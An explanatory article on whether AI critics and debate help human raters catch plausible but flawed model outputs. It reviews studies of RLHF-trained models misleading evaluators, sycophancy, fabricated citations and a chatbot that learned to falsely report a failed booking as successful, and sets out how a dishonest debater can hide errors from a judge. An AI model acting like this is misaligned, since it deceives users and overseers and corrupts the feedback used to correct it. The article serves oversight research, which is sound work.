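# Whether AI-assisted critique helps human raters catch convincing but flawed outputs

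## The problem of answers that look right and are wrong

In AI-assisted critique, one AI system helps a person, called a rater, judge the work of another. The rater may be grading a summary, a computer program or an answer to a medical question. The assistant points out flaws, argues for or against the answer, or looks up evidence. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are interested in this because they rely on raters to measure and train their models, and longer and more technical answers are harder to grade. AI-assisted critique is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check.

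Most of the trouble comes from convincing but flawed outputs, which are answers with a real error that a rater working alone tends to accept. Suppose a model summarises a forty-page lease and writes that the tenant may leave on thirty days' notice, when clause 31 requires ninety. The summary is clear and otherwise accurate, so a rater with three minutes will probably approve it. Errors that individual raters miss by chance average out over thousands of ratings. But if raters as a group do not check figures buried in long documents, they have a blind spot, a kind of flaw that they miss systematically. An assistant that reads all forty pages might remove the blind spot, but it is a model with blind spots of its own, and a rater who relies on it may simply exchange one set for the other.

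### How ratings become a training signal

Developers fine-tune most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores new answers by predicting how raters would judge them. They then repeatedly adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model does the scoring at this stage because paying people to read every answer would cost too much.

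The effect of a rater's blind spot on training can be estimated with a simple model. In the common Bradley–Terry form of the reward model, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to prefer either answer. If A scores one point higher, the rater prefers A about 73% of the time. In an idealised version of the final stage, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

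Suppose the untrained model gets the notice period right 80% of the time and produces a smoother but wrong summary 20% of the time, and raters who never open clause 31 prefer the smoother one 73% of the time. With β = 2, training multiplies the odds of the wrong summary by e², about 7.4, which raises its share from 20% to 65%. Had the raters checked the clause and preferred the correct summary 73% of the time, the same training would have cut the wrong summary's share to about 3%.

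Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each of a set of prompts in which a user stated a wrong belief, they also generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the error became more common on those prompts as the sample grew, and less common on the others. The proofs assume unlimited rating data, so they predict the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

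Raters sometimes miss a wrong answer because they cannot see what the model did. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on feedback from simulated users, some of whom wanted to book a ticket. The booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it mentioned the error, and over training it came to report that the booking had succeeded or to steer the user away from the trip. Because the users were language models, the experiment shows what behaviour such feedback encourages but gives little evidence of how often real people give it.

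A milder case reached a real product on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks probably contributed to the behaviour. The pre-release checks missed the problem. Automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

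### Wen and colleagues' experiment, and the dispute over it

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the main early demonstration of this problem with real people. The researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model for each of two tasks and then trained it with RLHF. In the first task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem.

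For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to the same task and the other on visitors' general preferences between chatbots on the Chatbot Arena website. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot, evaluators had written about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

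Thirty-five evaluators then had three minutes for each reading answer, with the passage at hand, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on test cases of their own. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Correctness barely moved in any of the three set-ups, but the evaluators' judgements did:

| Set-up | Change in approval (points) | Evaluation errors, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
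|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. Wen and colleagues computed it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. In the first set-up, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after it. Reduced effort does not explain the increase, since evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

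The evaluators' written reasons suggest how they went wrong. Before RLHF, the reading model invented evidence that was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. After RLHF, the invented evidence fitted the answer and the arguments were coherent. The trained programming model wrote denser code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators read it less and tested it more. In one case, its program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its mistake was easy to find. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

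It is now in doubt how much of this comes from ordinary RLHF. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll (the last a lead author of the booking experiment) examined the original code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the story. The language model was given only a shortened version during training, which in 86–88% of examples lacked enough information to settle the answer, according to a GPT-4o check. A model without that information can learn only to sound right. When they restored the full story, switched to a newer model that could fit it and had the model reason before answering, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was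 part of the design, since human evaluators work under it too.

The re-run covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. When it put the cuts back but kept the newer model and the reasoning step, the original pattern did not return, but the model learned little, and those two changes were not tested separately. In programming, where the cuts affected roughly a third of prompts, the ICLR Blogposts researchers would be somewhat surprised if the cuts accounted for most of the effect. The dispute does not affect the finding that evaluators with the passage in front of them accepted two thirds of the wrong answers from these particular models, but it weakens the claim that standard training produces such models by itself. It also strengthens the case for assistance, because the two versions of the reading experiment differ largely in whether the answer could be checked,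 and training rewarded persuasion when it could not.

Later work supports a weaker version of the original claim. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, followed two families of open models through their training stages. Accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points on school mathematics, yet the three AI models used as raters became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones by reading the explanations. In one family, preference optimization made some wrong answers harder to catch. Of the wrong answers that had looked right without an explanation, raters who read one caught 71.7% before this step and 60.2% after. The researchers had compared the raters' judgements with those of 19 students in a separate study of 40 problems. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a top rating to above 80% and also increased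 several forms of misleading language.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) found that fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. A simple scorer based only on the citations' surface features rated the post-trained output higher 86% of the time. His answer to whether rewards cause the fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", since plain instruction-following would produce much the same pattern. The most hopeful result comes from *RLHS*, in which Liang (2025) showed evaluators plausible simulated outcomes of an AI's advice before asking for their feedback. Models trained on that feedback were better aligned than models trained on immediate reactions.

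### Forms of assistance

Liang's evaluators saw consequences of the answers they rated. Most proposals instead give the rater help more like a colleague's, and they differ in how much of the work they leave to the rater.

A list of critiques leaves the rater the most to check. A critique is a written comment that points out a specific flaw, such as "clause 31 requires ninety days", and a critic is a model trained or prompted to write critiques. The rater checks each critique and decides, spending some time on flaws that are not there. A verdict with reasons, in which the assistant declares the lease summary wrong and explains why, is quicker to use but easier to follow blindly. With bare evidence, the assistant sets clause 31 beside the summary without giving a verdict, so the rater has none to defer to but can still go wrong because of what the assistant left out. In open conversation the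 rater asks questions, which works well for someone who already half-suspects the notice period is wrong and less well for someone who does not.

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and the rater, called the judge, decides between them. Researchers hope this gives each debater a reason to expose the other's errors, and theorists have proved versions of this under idealised conditions. Experimenters often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge for a single answer. That answer is usually assigned, and is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for.

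All of these depend on the help being easier to check than the answer. That is a reasonable assumption for the lease, because the critique lets the rater read one line instead of searching forty pages. If the flaw were a doubtful reading of case law, the rater might be no better able to judge the critique than the summary.

### How a study can know the truth

To measure any of this, researchers need to know which answers are flawed when their raters do not. One method is to plant errors, as in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos. The researchers inserted errors into the system's output and asked experts how far they agreed with it. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors (the catch rate) and objected to 10% of the correct outputs (the false-alarm rate). Neither rate means much alone, since a rater who objects to everything has a perfect catch rate.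 Noticing an error also does not always lead a rater to act on it. The experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the system's output contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct.

Researchers can be certain that planted flaws exist, but those flaws may not resemble the ones that a model trained for approval produces. Wen and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they adapted a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately built to write bad code. On their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than chance. Questions with known answers avoid this problem because the model makes the errors itself. In the same study, three to five people without time limits agreed on the answers for the reading task, and the programming task had an average of 34 tests per problem. But such questions exist only where someone can write an answer key, and a correct final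 answer may still rest on bad reasoning. Expert labels can also cover summaries and real software, but experts miss some flaws. If a critic finds a real flaw that every expert missed, it will be counted as a false alarm.

### Why three comparisons are needed

Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a model is right on 90% of questions, a rater who accepts every answer scores 90% and catches no errors. Studies of assisted raters can mislead in the same way, so they need to measure the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together on the same answers.

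Take an invented case. A rater judges 100 answers as sound or flawed, first alone and later, on a comparable set, with an assistant that gives a verdict and reasons. The numbers of correct judgements are these:

| | Answers | Rater alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI verdict right | 85 | 56 | 85 | 74 |
| AI verdict wrong | 15 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| All answers | 100 | 65 | 85 | 78 |

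A study with only the first and last of these conditions would correctly report that assistance raised accuracy by 13 points. Yet accepting every AI verdict unread would have scored 85, seven more than the pair. The rater under-relied on the assistant by rejecting 11 correct verdicts, and gained only four answers by overruling wrong ones. The rater also over-relied on it, judging only four of the 15 answers the AI got wrong correctly, compared with the nine the rater would have judged correctly alone. Complementarity, where a human and an AI together do better than either does alone, would need a score above 85. A rater who always knew when to trust the assistant would score 94.

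Those five lost answers matter even though average accuracy has gone up. If the AI's 15 mistakes were all flawed answers that it judged sound, the rater now accepts five that they would have caught unaided. That may be an acceptable trade-off for a single round of checking. But if the pair's judgements are used to train a model, the 100 answers stop being a representative sample, because training makes the answers that get past the pair more common.

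## Theoretical reasons why assistance should work or fail

AI assistance should help raters because checking a flaw takes less effort than finding one. A rater who could not have found an error in the time available can still confirm it once an AI critic points it out.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, formalised this idea with complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much computation they take. They modelled the rater as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a rater can solve the class of problems known as P. If a powerful model supplies a candidate solution, the rater only has to check it, so together they can solve problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find, as with a large sudoku.

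However, a single critique can only show that the summary has a flaw, not that it has none, because ruling out flaws means checking all forty pages. A rater who receives no critique learns something only if the critic would probably have found a flaw if one existed. A critique can also be wrong. For example, clause 38 might exempt residential tenants from clause 31, and the rater would then need someone to point this out.

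### Debate and the assumptions behind it

Irving and colleagues proposed letting this exchange continue as a debate. The two models take turns making short statements, so an answer followed by a single critique is a two-statement debate. The judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, and the other model loses. In their illustration, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after every statement, and the debate ends when one debater no longer believes that another statement would help. The judge sees only one line of argument, not a full comparison of the two places, but that line should run through the most contested points if both debaters play well.

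A counting problem shows why longer debates can settle much harder questions. Suppose the judge must decide how many prime numbers there are below a billion but can test only one number. Alice gives a total and splits it into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. They repeat this on the half he disputes, and after about thirty rounds they reach a single number that the judge can test. Because Bob can trace any wrong total to an error the judge can see, Alice's only safe strategy is to give the right total at the start.

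Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play can solve any problem in PSPACE if the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is far larger.

The debate proof assumes that the debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power, and it lets the mathematician choose a judge that suits the problem. It therefore shows that a suitable polynomial-time judge exists, but leaves open whether a tired rater with only a few minutes would be one. Irving and colleagues described the result as an analogy, and for real debates they relied on the empirical claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They also noted that the debaters need to be about equally strong, since a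 stronger one may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. This condition may not hold for an ordinary critic, which can be weaker than the model whose work it reviews.

The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two search programs took turns choosing the pixels, one to support the true digit and the other to support a false digit it had to name in advance, the judge chose the true digit 88.9% of the time. When the second program did not have to name its digit in advance, the judge chose the true digit 74.4% of the time.

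When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely, but in debate the successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspected that the cause was a rule that let debaters reveal only the pixels that made up the digit. The best proof that a 5 is not an 8 is a blank pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest program could not show one. Debate improved average accuracy a great deal but left a small, predictable weakness that a model trained to win could learn to exploit.

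### Flaws that nobody can locate

The assumption of unlimited computing power caused problems when people first played the debate game. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

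In their method for building such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues for the subclaim in the same way, and so on. After enough steps, the debater is either defending something true or has collected false premises from which almost anything follows. The opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot say which of the many plausible steps is at fault.

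Barnes and Christiano also gave a mathematical illustration, though they did not expect this particular case to defeat a real debate. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Well-known tests quickly show that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who argues that it has no prime factors can split the argument into two claims, that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one claim is false but would have to factor the number to say which. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof contains a mistake without locating it. If the judge follows either argument down to a single step, that step will almost always be correct.

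Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can trust only claims in roughly the class MA, which is far less than PSPACE. These are the claims a judge could verify from a written proof with the help of random spot checks. Cleverly selecting which parts to examine then adds little over writing out the whole argument for a checker to read. Critics face the same problem. A critic may be able to tell from a program's behaviour that it contains a bug without being able to find the line, which leaves the rater with nothing to confirm. If the rater gives credit for unsupported suspicion, a careless critic can cast doubt on correct work just as easily.

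The first theoretical reply avoided recursion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this written argument can be too long to produce even when the model's own reasoning is short.

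*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursion but changes who has to find the error. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true, without having to identify a false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she considers wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down. This continues until the dispute is small enough for a person to judge. In each round, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and Bob loses the same amount.

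Suppose Alice divides a false conclusion into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she does the same one level down, the error is at most about 0.01, so hiding the flaw gets her almost no reward. She also gets a reward at the start for agreeing with Bob's estimate of the overall answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can produce estimates that she cannot tell from the truth on average, so she cannot reliably get that reward by lying.

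The protocol now has difficulty with some correct arguments, because a cautious Bob can assign low probabilities to many true subclaims. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors that affect each subclaim with probability at most ε can overturn the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with a hundred steps that all have to hold is much more fragile. If exactly one step is false and each is equally likely to be false, every step has a 1% chance of error but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100.

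Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol errs by rejecting sound but delicate arguments, which is safer than accepting false ones. For code, the limitation means that Alice must supply enough tests that the verdict doesn't depend on any single one. The guarantee may also take a lot of computation to obtain. An honest prover's assured payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of recursion. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096. The bound on Bob's computation grows with the inverse square of the precision he needs, which here gives a factor of over 16 million. These are worst-case bounds, and training might need far less. The team corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem. Li's *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a better protocol for the same class of problems and proves that no other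 protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can beat it on any instance.

### Judges who err in the same direction

All of these results assume that the judge rules correctly on the last, smallest claim. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one likes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge rejects. A debater that chooses where the argument goes can also look for claims that judges get wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that a few errors in judging can cause a large error in what a model learns.

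The first remedy Irving and colleagues suggested was a majority vote of several judges. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) have developed this idea, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). They argue on theoretical grounds that systematic judge errors can let a dishonest debater win, and that a diverse jury might prevent this.

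Taking a majority vote among judges reduces scattered errors but amplifies common ones. If each judge has an independent 30% chance of being wrong about a claim, a majority of fifteen judges is wrong only 5% of the time. But if 70% of the people in the pool get the claim wrong, a majority of fifteen is wrong 95% of the time. A dishonest debater will steer towards claims that most people get wrong, which is why Voudouris and colleagues consider it essential to protect against the worst claim a debater can reach, not just the average one.

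Diversity helps only if the judges make different errors. Carro and colleagues found that when most copies of one AI model on a panel held the same planted false belief, a majority vote preserved the error. Mixing models doesn't fully solve the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that juries drawn from several model families still did worse than independent errors would predict. Human judges with different training and opinions may have different weaknesses, but there is less reason to expect this on technical questions outside everyone's expertise.

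### A rater who makes mistakes while checking

Debate theorists usually let human judgement define the correct answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead treats the person as a checker who sometimes makes mistakes, which is closer to a rater's position. One language model defends a fixed claim. In each round the person picks something to check, and the model supplies the details. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset threshold. The person rejects the claim if a check fails or the rounds run out.

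Zhang and colleagues' guarantees require two bounds to hold in every round. One limits how often a check lets a false claim pass, and the other limits how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. They proved that, under these bounds, the person's chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, whatever strategy the model uses. The chance that a true claim succeeds is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chances that the model responds adequately and the person checks correctly.

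Strengthening one of these two guarantees can weaken the other. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a conference organiser checks a schedule by picking one of its requirements at random. If there are 20 requirements and one is violated, a single check misses the problem up to 95% of the time, and it takes 59 checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 99% of the time and wrongly finds a conflict otherwise, a perfect schedule passes all 59 checks only 55% of the time. If each check instead exposed a bad schedule half the time, five checks would be enough, and a good schedule would pass all five 95% of the time.

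The model therefore favours small checks that are easy to carry out and likely to reveal a problem. Zhang and colleagues identify conditions under which a series of local checks meets both targets while a single overall inspection with the same effort does not. Their examples assume values for human reliability, and their simulations used a second language model as the checker, so neither measures how well people check. The bounds are also hard to establish for much of what raters grade. A random check of a schedule has a known chance of finding a conflict, but nobody can state the chance that a rater's question about a legal argument will expose a flaw. The bounds must hold after every possible exchange, including one in which the AI has steered the questions towards what the rater checks badly.

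### Closing a blind spot and relocating it

The effect of a critic on a rater depends on what the critic flags, how often the rater believes it, and how carefully the rater checks everything else. In a hypothetical example, an unaided rater catches 30% of every kind of flaw, or 30 out of 100. A critic flags 60 of the 100, and the rater accepts 80% of those flags, catching 48 flaws. The rater searches less carefully where the critic has flagged nothing, and catches 15% of the remaining 40 flaws, or 6. The assisted rater catches 54 flaws in total, compared with 30 without the critic.

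The total can hide a loss. Suppose that 80 of the flaws are wrong figures and 20 are misleading omissions, and that the critic is much better at figures:

| Kind of flaw | Number | Rater alone catches | Critic flags | Rater with critic catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | 80 | 24 | 58 | 49.7 |
| Misleading omissions | 20 | 6 | 2 | 4.3 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 60 | 54 |

With the critic's help, the rater catches 62% of wrong figures, up from 30%, but only 21.5% of omissions, down from 30%. Of every 100 omissions, the critic flags 10, and the rater accepts 8 of those flags and finds 13.5 of the other 90. If developers train a model on these assisted judgements, omissions are penalised less often than wrong figures, so training can push the model to make more of them. Once omissions make up more than about 79% of flaws, the rater catches fewer flaws with the critic than alone.

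Assume that a rater working alone catches 30% of flaws, while a rater with a critic catches 80% of the flaws the critic flags and 15% of the rest. If the critic flags a share f of the flaws, the pair catches 0.8f + 0.15(1 − f). This equals 0.30 when f is about 23%, so the critic has to flag at least that share of a given kind of flaw to be useful for that kind. The break-even point exists because the rater's attention drops when a critic is present. If the rater still caught 30% of the unflagged flaws, any critic would do at least as well as none, but this would be hard in practice because checking flags leaves less time for searching.

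Assistance closes a blind spot if, compared with the rater working alone, it raises the catch rate for that kind of flaw and lowers it for no other kind. It relocates a blind spot if it raises the catch rate for some kinds of flaw but lowers it for at least one other, as the critic in the table does. The definition has to cover every kind of flaw that the author model could learn to make, including kinds that are rare in the sample on which developers test the critic.

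Relocation can still be an improvement. The unaided rater in the example is equally good at catching every kind of flaw, so the model has no weak spot to exploit in training. Real raters are better at catching some flaws than others, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators, working without an assistant, caught fewer wrong answers after the model was trained. The fair comparison is therefore between the rater's catch rate after a model has trained against the rater alone and the pair's after a model has trained against the pair. A pair that ends at 21.5% is better than a lone rater who ends at 10%, and worse than one who stays at 30%.

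The example also leaves out false alarms. A rater who accepts 80% of correct flags will also accept some incorrect ones and mark down sound answers. How carefully the rater checks flags affects how many of each kind they accept. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped an AI judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said.

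A critic is less useful than its flag rate suggests if it misses the same flaws as the rater. Suppose a critic flags 30 of 100 flaws. If these are unrelated to the ones the rater would find, the rater accepts 24 of the flags and finds 10.5 of the other 70 flaws, for a total of 34.5. If they are exactly the 30 that the rater would have found alone, neither can find the other 70, so the pair catches at most 30, and only 24 if the rater still rejects a fifth of the flags. The critic's usefulness depends on how many flaws it finds that the rater would miss, and its overall catch rate does not measure this.

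Errors that the critic shares with the author model cause a different problem, which can arise without any training against the pair. If the author misstates a point of tenancy law because its training data contained the mistake, a critic built from the same data will probably accept it. The critic might flag 60% of the errors researchers plant but a much smaller share of the author's own. Debate has a similar problem. Irving and colleagues suggested using the same network for both debaters to keep them evenly matched, but two copies are likely to share false beliefs, and neither has any reason to challenge a claim that both take to be true.

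## Experiments with written critiques of summaries

The earliest substantial test of critiques with human raters used a task much like checking the lease summary. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to summarise texts and to point out flaws in summaries. Raters found more flaws with the model's critiques than without them, but even then they missed more than half of the flaws that people had planted to deceive them.

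### The task and the eight critiques

Each task paired a passage, such as a short story, a Wikipedia article or a news report, with a question about one aspect of it. The answer was a summary of at most a paragraph. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and its critique pointed out that the setting is a video game. OpenAI's contractors wrote thousands of summaries and critiques and marked which model-written critiques were valid and helpful. A single model learned all of these tasks by imitating the contractors. Because the same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, Saunders and colleagues expected the critic to have access to any mistake the summariser could recognise.

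The experiment used passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Raters had to write as many different critiques of a summary as they could, with no time limit, and were told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. Assisted raters also saw up to eight critiques from the model. The interface removed duplicates, sorted the rest by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was, and displayed that estimate. Raters could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it.

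Each question came with three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote two, one honest and one with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Six raters who were new to the text judged one summary each, with one assisted and one unassisted rater per summary. In one case, the honest summary stated that Azerbaijan's interior ministry prevents offences by the police service and its own staff. The misleading version replaced the police service with judges. The unassisted rater listed two omissions but missed the switch, while the assisted rater adopted a model critique that identified it.

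### More flaws found, most planted flaws missed

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model summaries in which the rater found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The first three rows cover only the misleading summaries. The contractor who planted each flaw checked whether the raters' critiques mentioned it and whether their other critiques were valid. The first two figures each have a standard error of five points, so the 18-point gain is about two and a half times its own standard error. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

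Two unassisted raters would together find the planted flaw 47% of the time (1 − 0.73²) if they missed flaws independently. The critiques therefore helped about as much as adding a second rater, and they hardly changed how long a rater took. Two raters who tend to miss the same flaws would do worse than 47%, so the comparison favors the second rater.

The share of valid critiques matters because assisted raters mostly copied the model's text, editing only 15.3% of the critiques they used. Saunders and colleagues had found the model's critiques helpful much less often than human ones, so indiscriminate copying would probably have lowered the share of valid critiques by more than two points. Even if the share stays constant, however, more critiques mean more false alarms. The figures imply that invalid critiques rose from about 0.23 to about 0.39 per summary. Every summary in this check had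 a planted flaw, so the check gives no false-alarm rate for sound summaries.

Nobody checked the raters' critiques of the model's own summaries in this way. Assisted raters found fault with many more of these summaries and rated them lower. This would happen if the AI critiques revealed real flaws, but also if they led raters to accept objections that did not matter. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that a misleading critique of a good summary may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. The scores shown beside the critiques may have made this worse, since people can rely too much on such labels.

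### Limits of the result

Most of the extra critiques were about minor flaws and omissions. Critiques of inaccuracies and critical flaws also increased, but by less. In one random sample of the critic's output, all five critiques were about the same misspelt word, and raters rejected two of them because they proposed the wrong correction.

The critic appears to have helped raters notice flaws they would have missed without making them overlook others, since no category of flaw became less common in their critiques. But the categories were broad (coverage, accuracy, coherence and other), so raters could have started missing some kinds of flaw within a category. In one published example, a model summarised a story in which the narrator finds a colleague lying face down. The unassisted rater objected that the narrator runs to him, while the summary said she walked, and gave the summary 4 out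 of 7. The assisted rater recorded only a copied complaint about extraneous information and gave it 6. One pair of raters is little evidence, but this is how a rater would behave if their attention followed the critic's list. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) mentions a feasibility study in which a detailed AI critique covered a lot of evidence but also seemed to influence which issues human supervisors attended to.

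A more basic limit is that the critic learned from the same pool of contractors who served as raters. Saunders and colleagues described the effect as using the model to make their raters more careful, and noted that it was unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written. Such a critic can remind a rater of a paragraph they skipped, but it is much less likely to expose a kind of flaw that the whole pool overlooks, because the contractors' examples would not contain it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that critiques help with flaws individual raters happen to miss than with flaws the whole pool misses.

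The task was also easy. OpenAI's summary of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), noted that people understand this kind of summarization well, need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and were at least as capable as the models, so the result may not carry over to harder tasks.

Saunders and colleagues first tried a task closer to what RLHF needs, in which raters compared summaries and chose the better one. They treated the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as correct. By this standard, human-written critiques made a single rater significantly more accurate. Model-written critiques made raters faster, but the gain in accuracy was small and within the noise. Measuring an effect required so much labelling that the researchers dropped the task and switched to counting critiques.

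This gap in the evidence matters because a reward model learns from differences between answers. If critiques lowered every summary's rating by 0.7 points, the summaries' order would stay the same, and the reward model would learn nothing new. A panel of unassisted raters is also a poor standard here, since it has the same blind spots as the raters.

In a smaller test of how many critiques to show, raters found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight, and all three groups took about six minutes. In a second small test, adding quotations from the passage did not help raters find more flaws but saved them a little under a minute. Simply highlighting the wording shared by the critique and the passage saved almost as much time.

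### Telling that a summary is bad and saying why

Saunders and colleagues compared how well the same model generated answers, discriminated between good and bad ones, and critiqued them, to find out whether their critic could detect flaws that it could not explain. Discrimination here means estimating the probability that an answer contains any flaw. They called the differences between these abilities generator-discriminator-critique gaps.

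To put the three abilities on one scale, the researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and some method picks one. Suppose the model writes two summaries of the lease. To measure discrimination, the researchers keep the summary to which the model assigns the lower probability of a flaw. To measure critique, they have the model write one critique of each summary and a person check whether each critique is valid and how serious it is. They then keep the summary with the less serious valid critique. Raters compare the quality of the summaries that each method keeps with that of a summary taken without any selection.

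A method that always picks the better of two summaries would win 75% of comparisons against a random pick from the same pair. Half the time, both picks are the same summary, which counts as half a win, and otherwise the method's pick is better. With N summaries, the highest possible win rate is 1 − 1/(2N).

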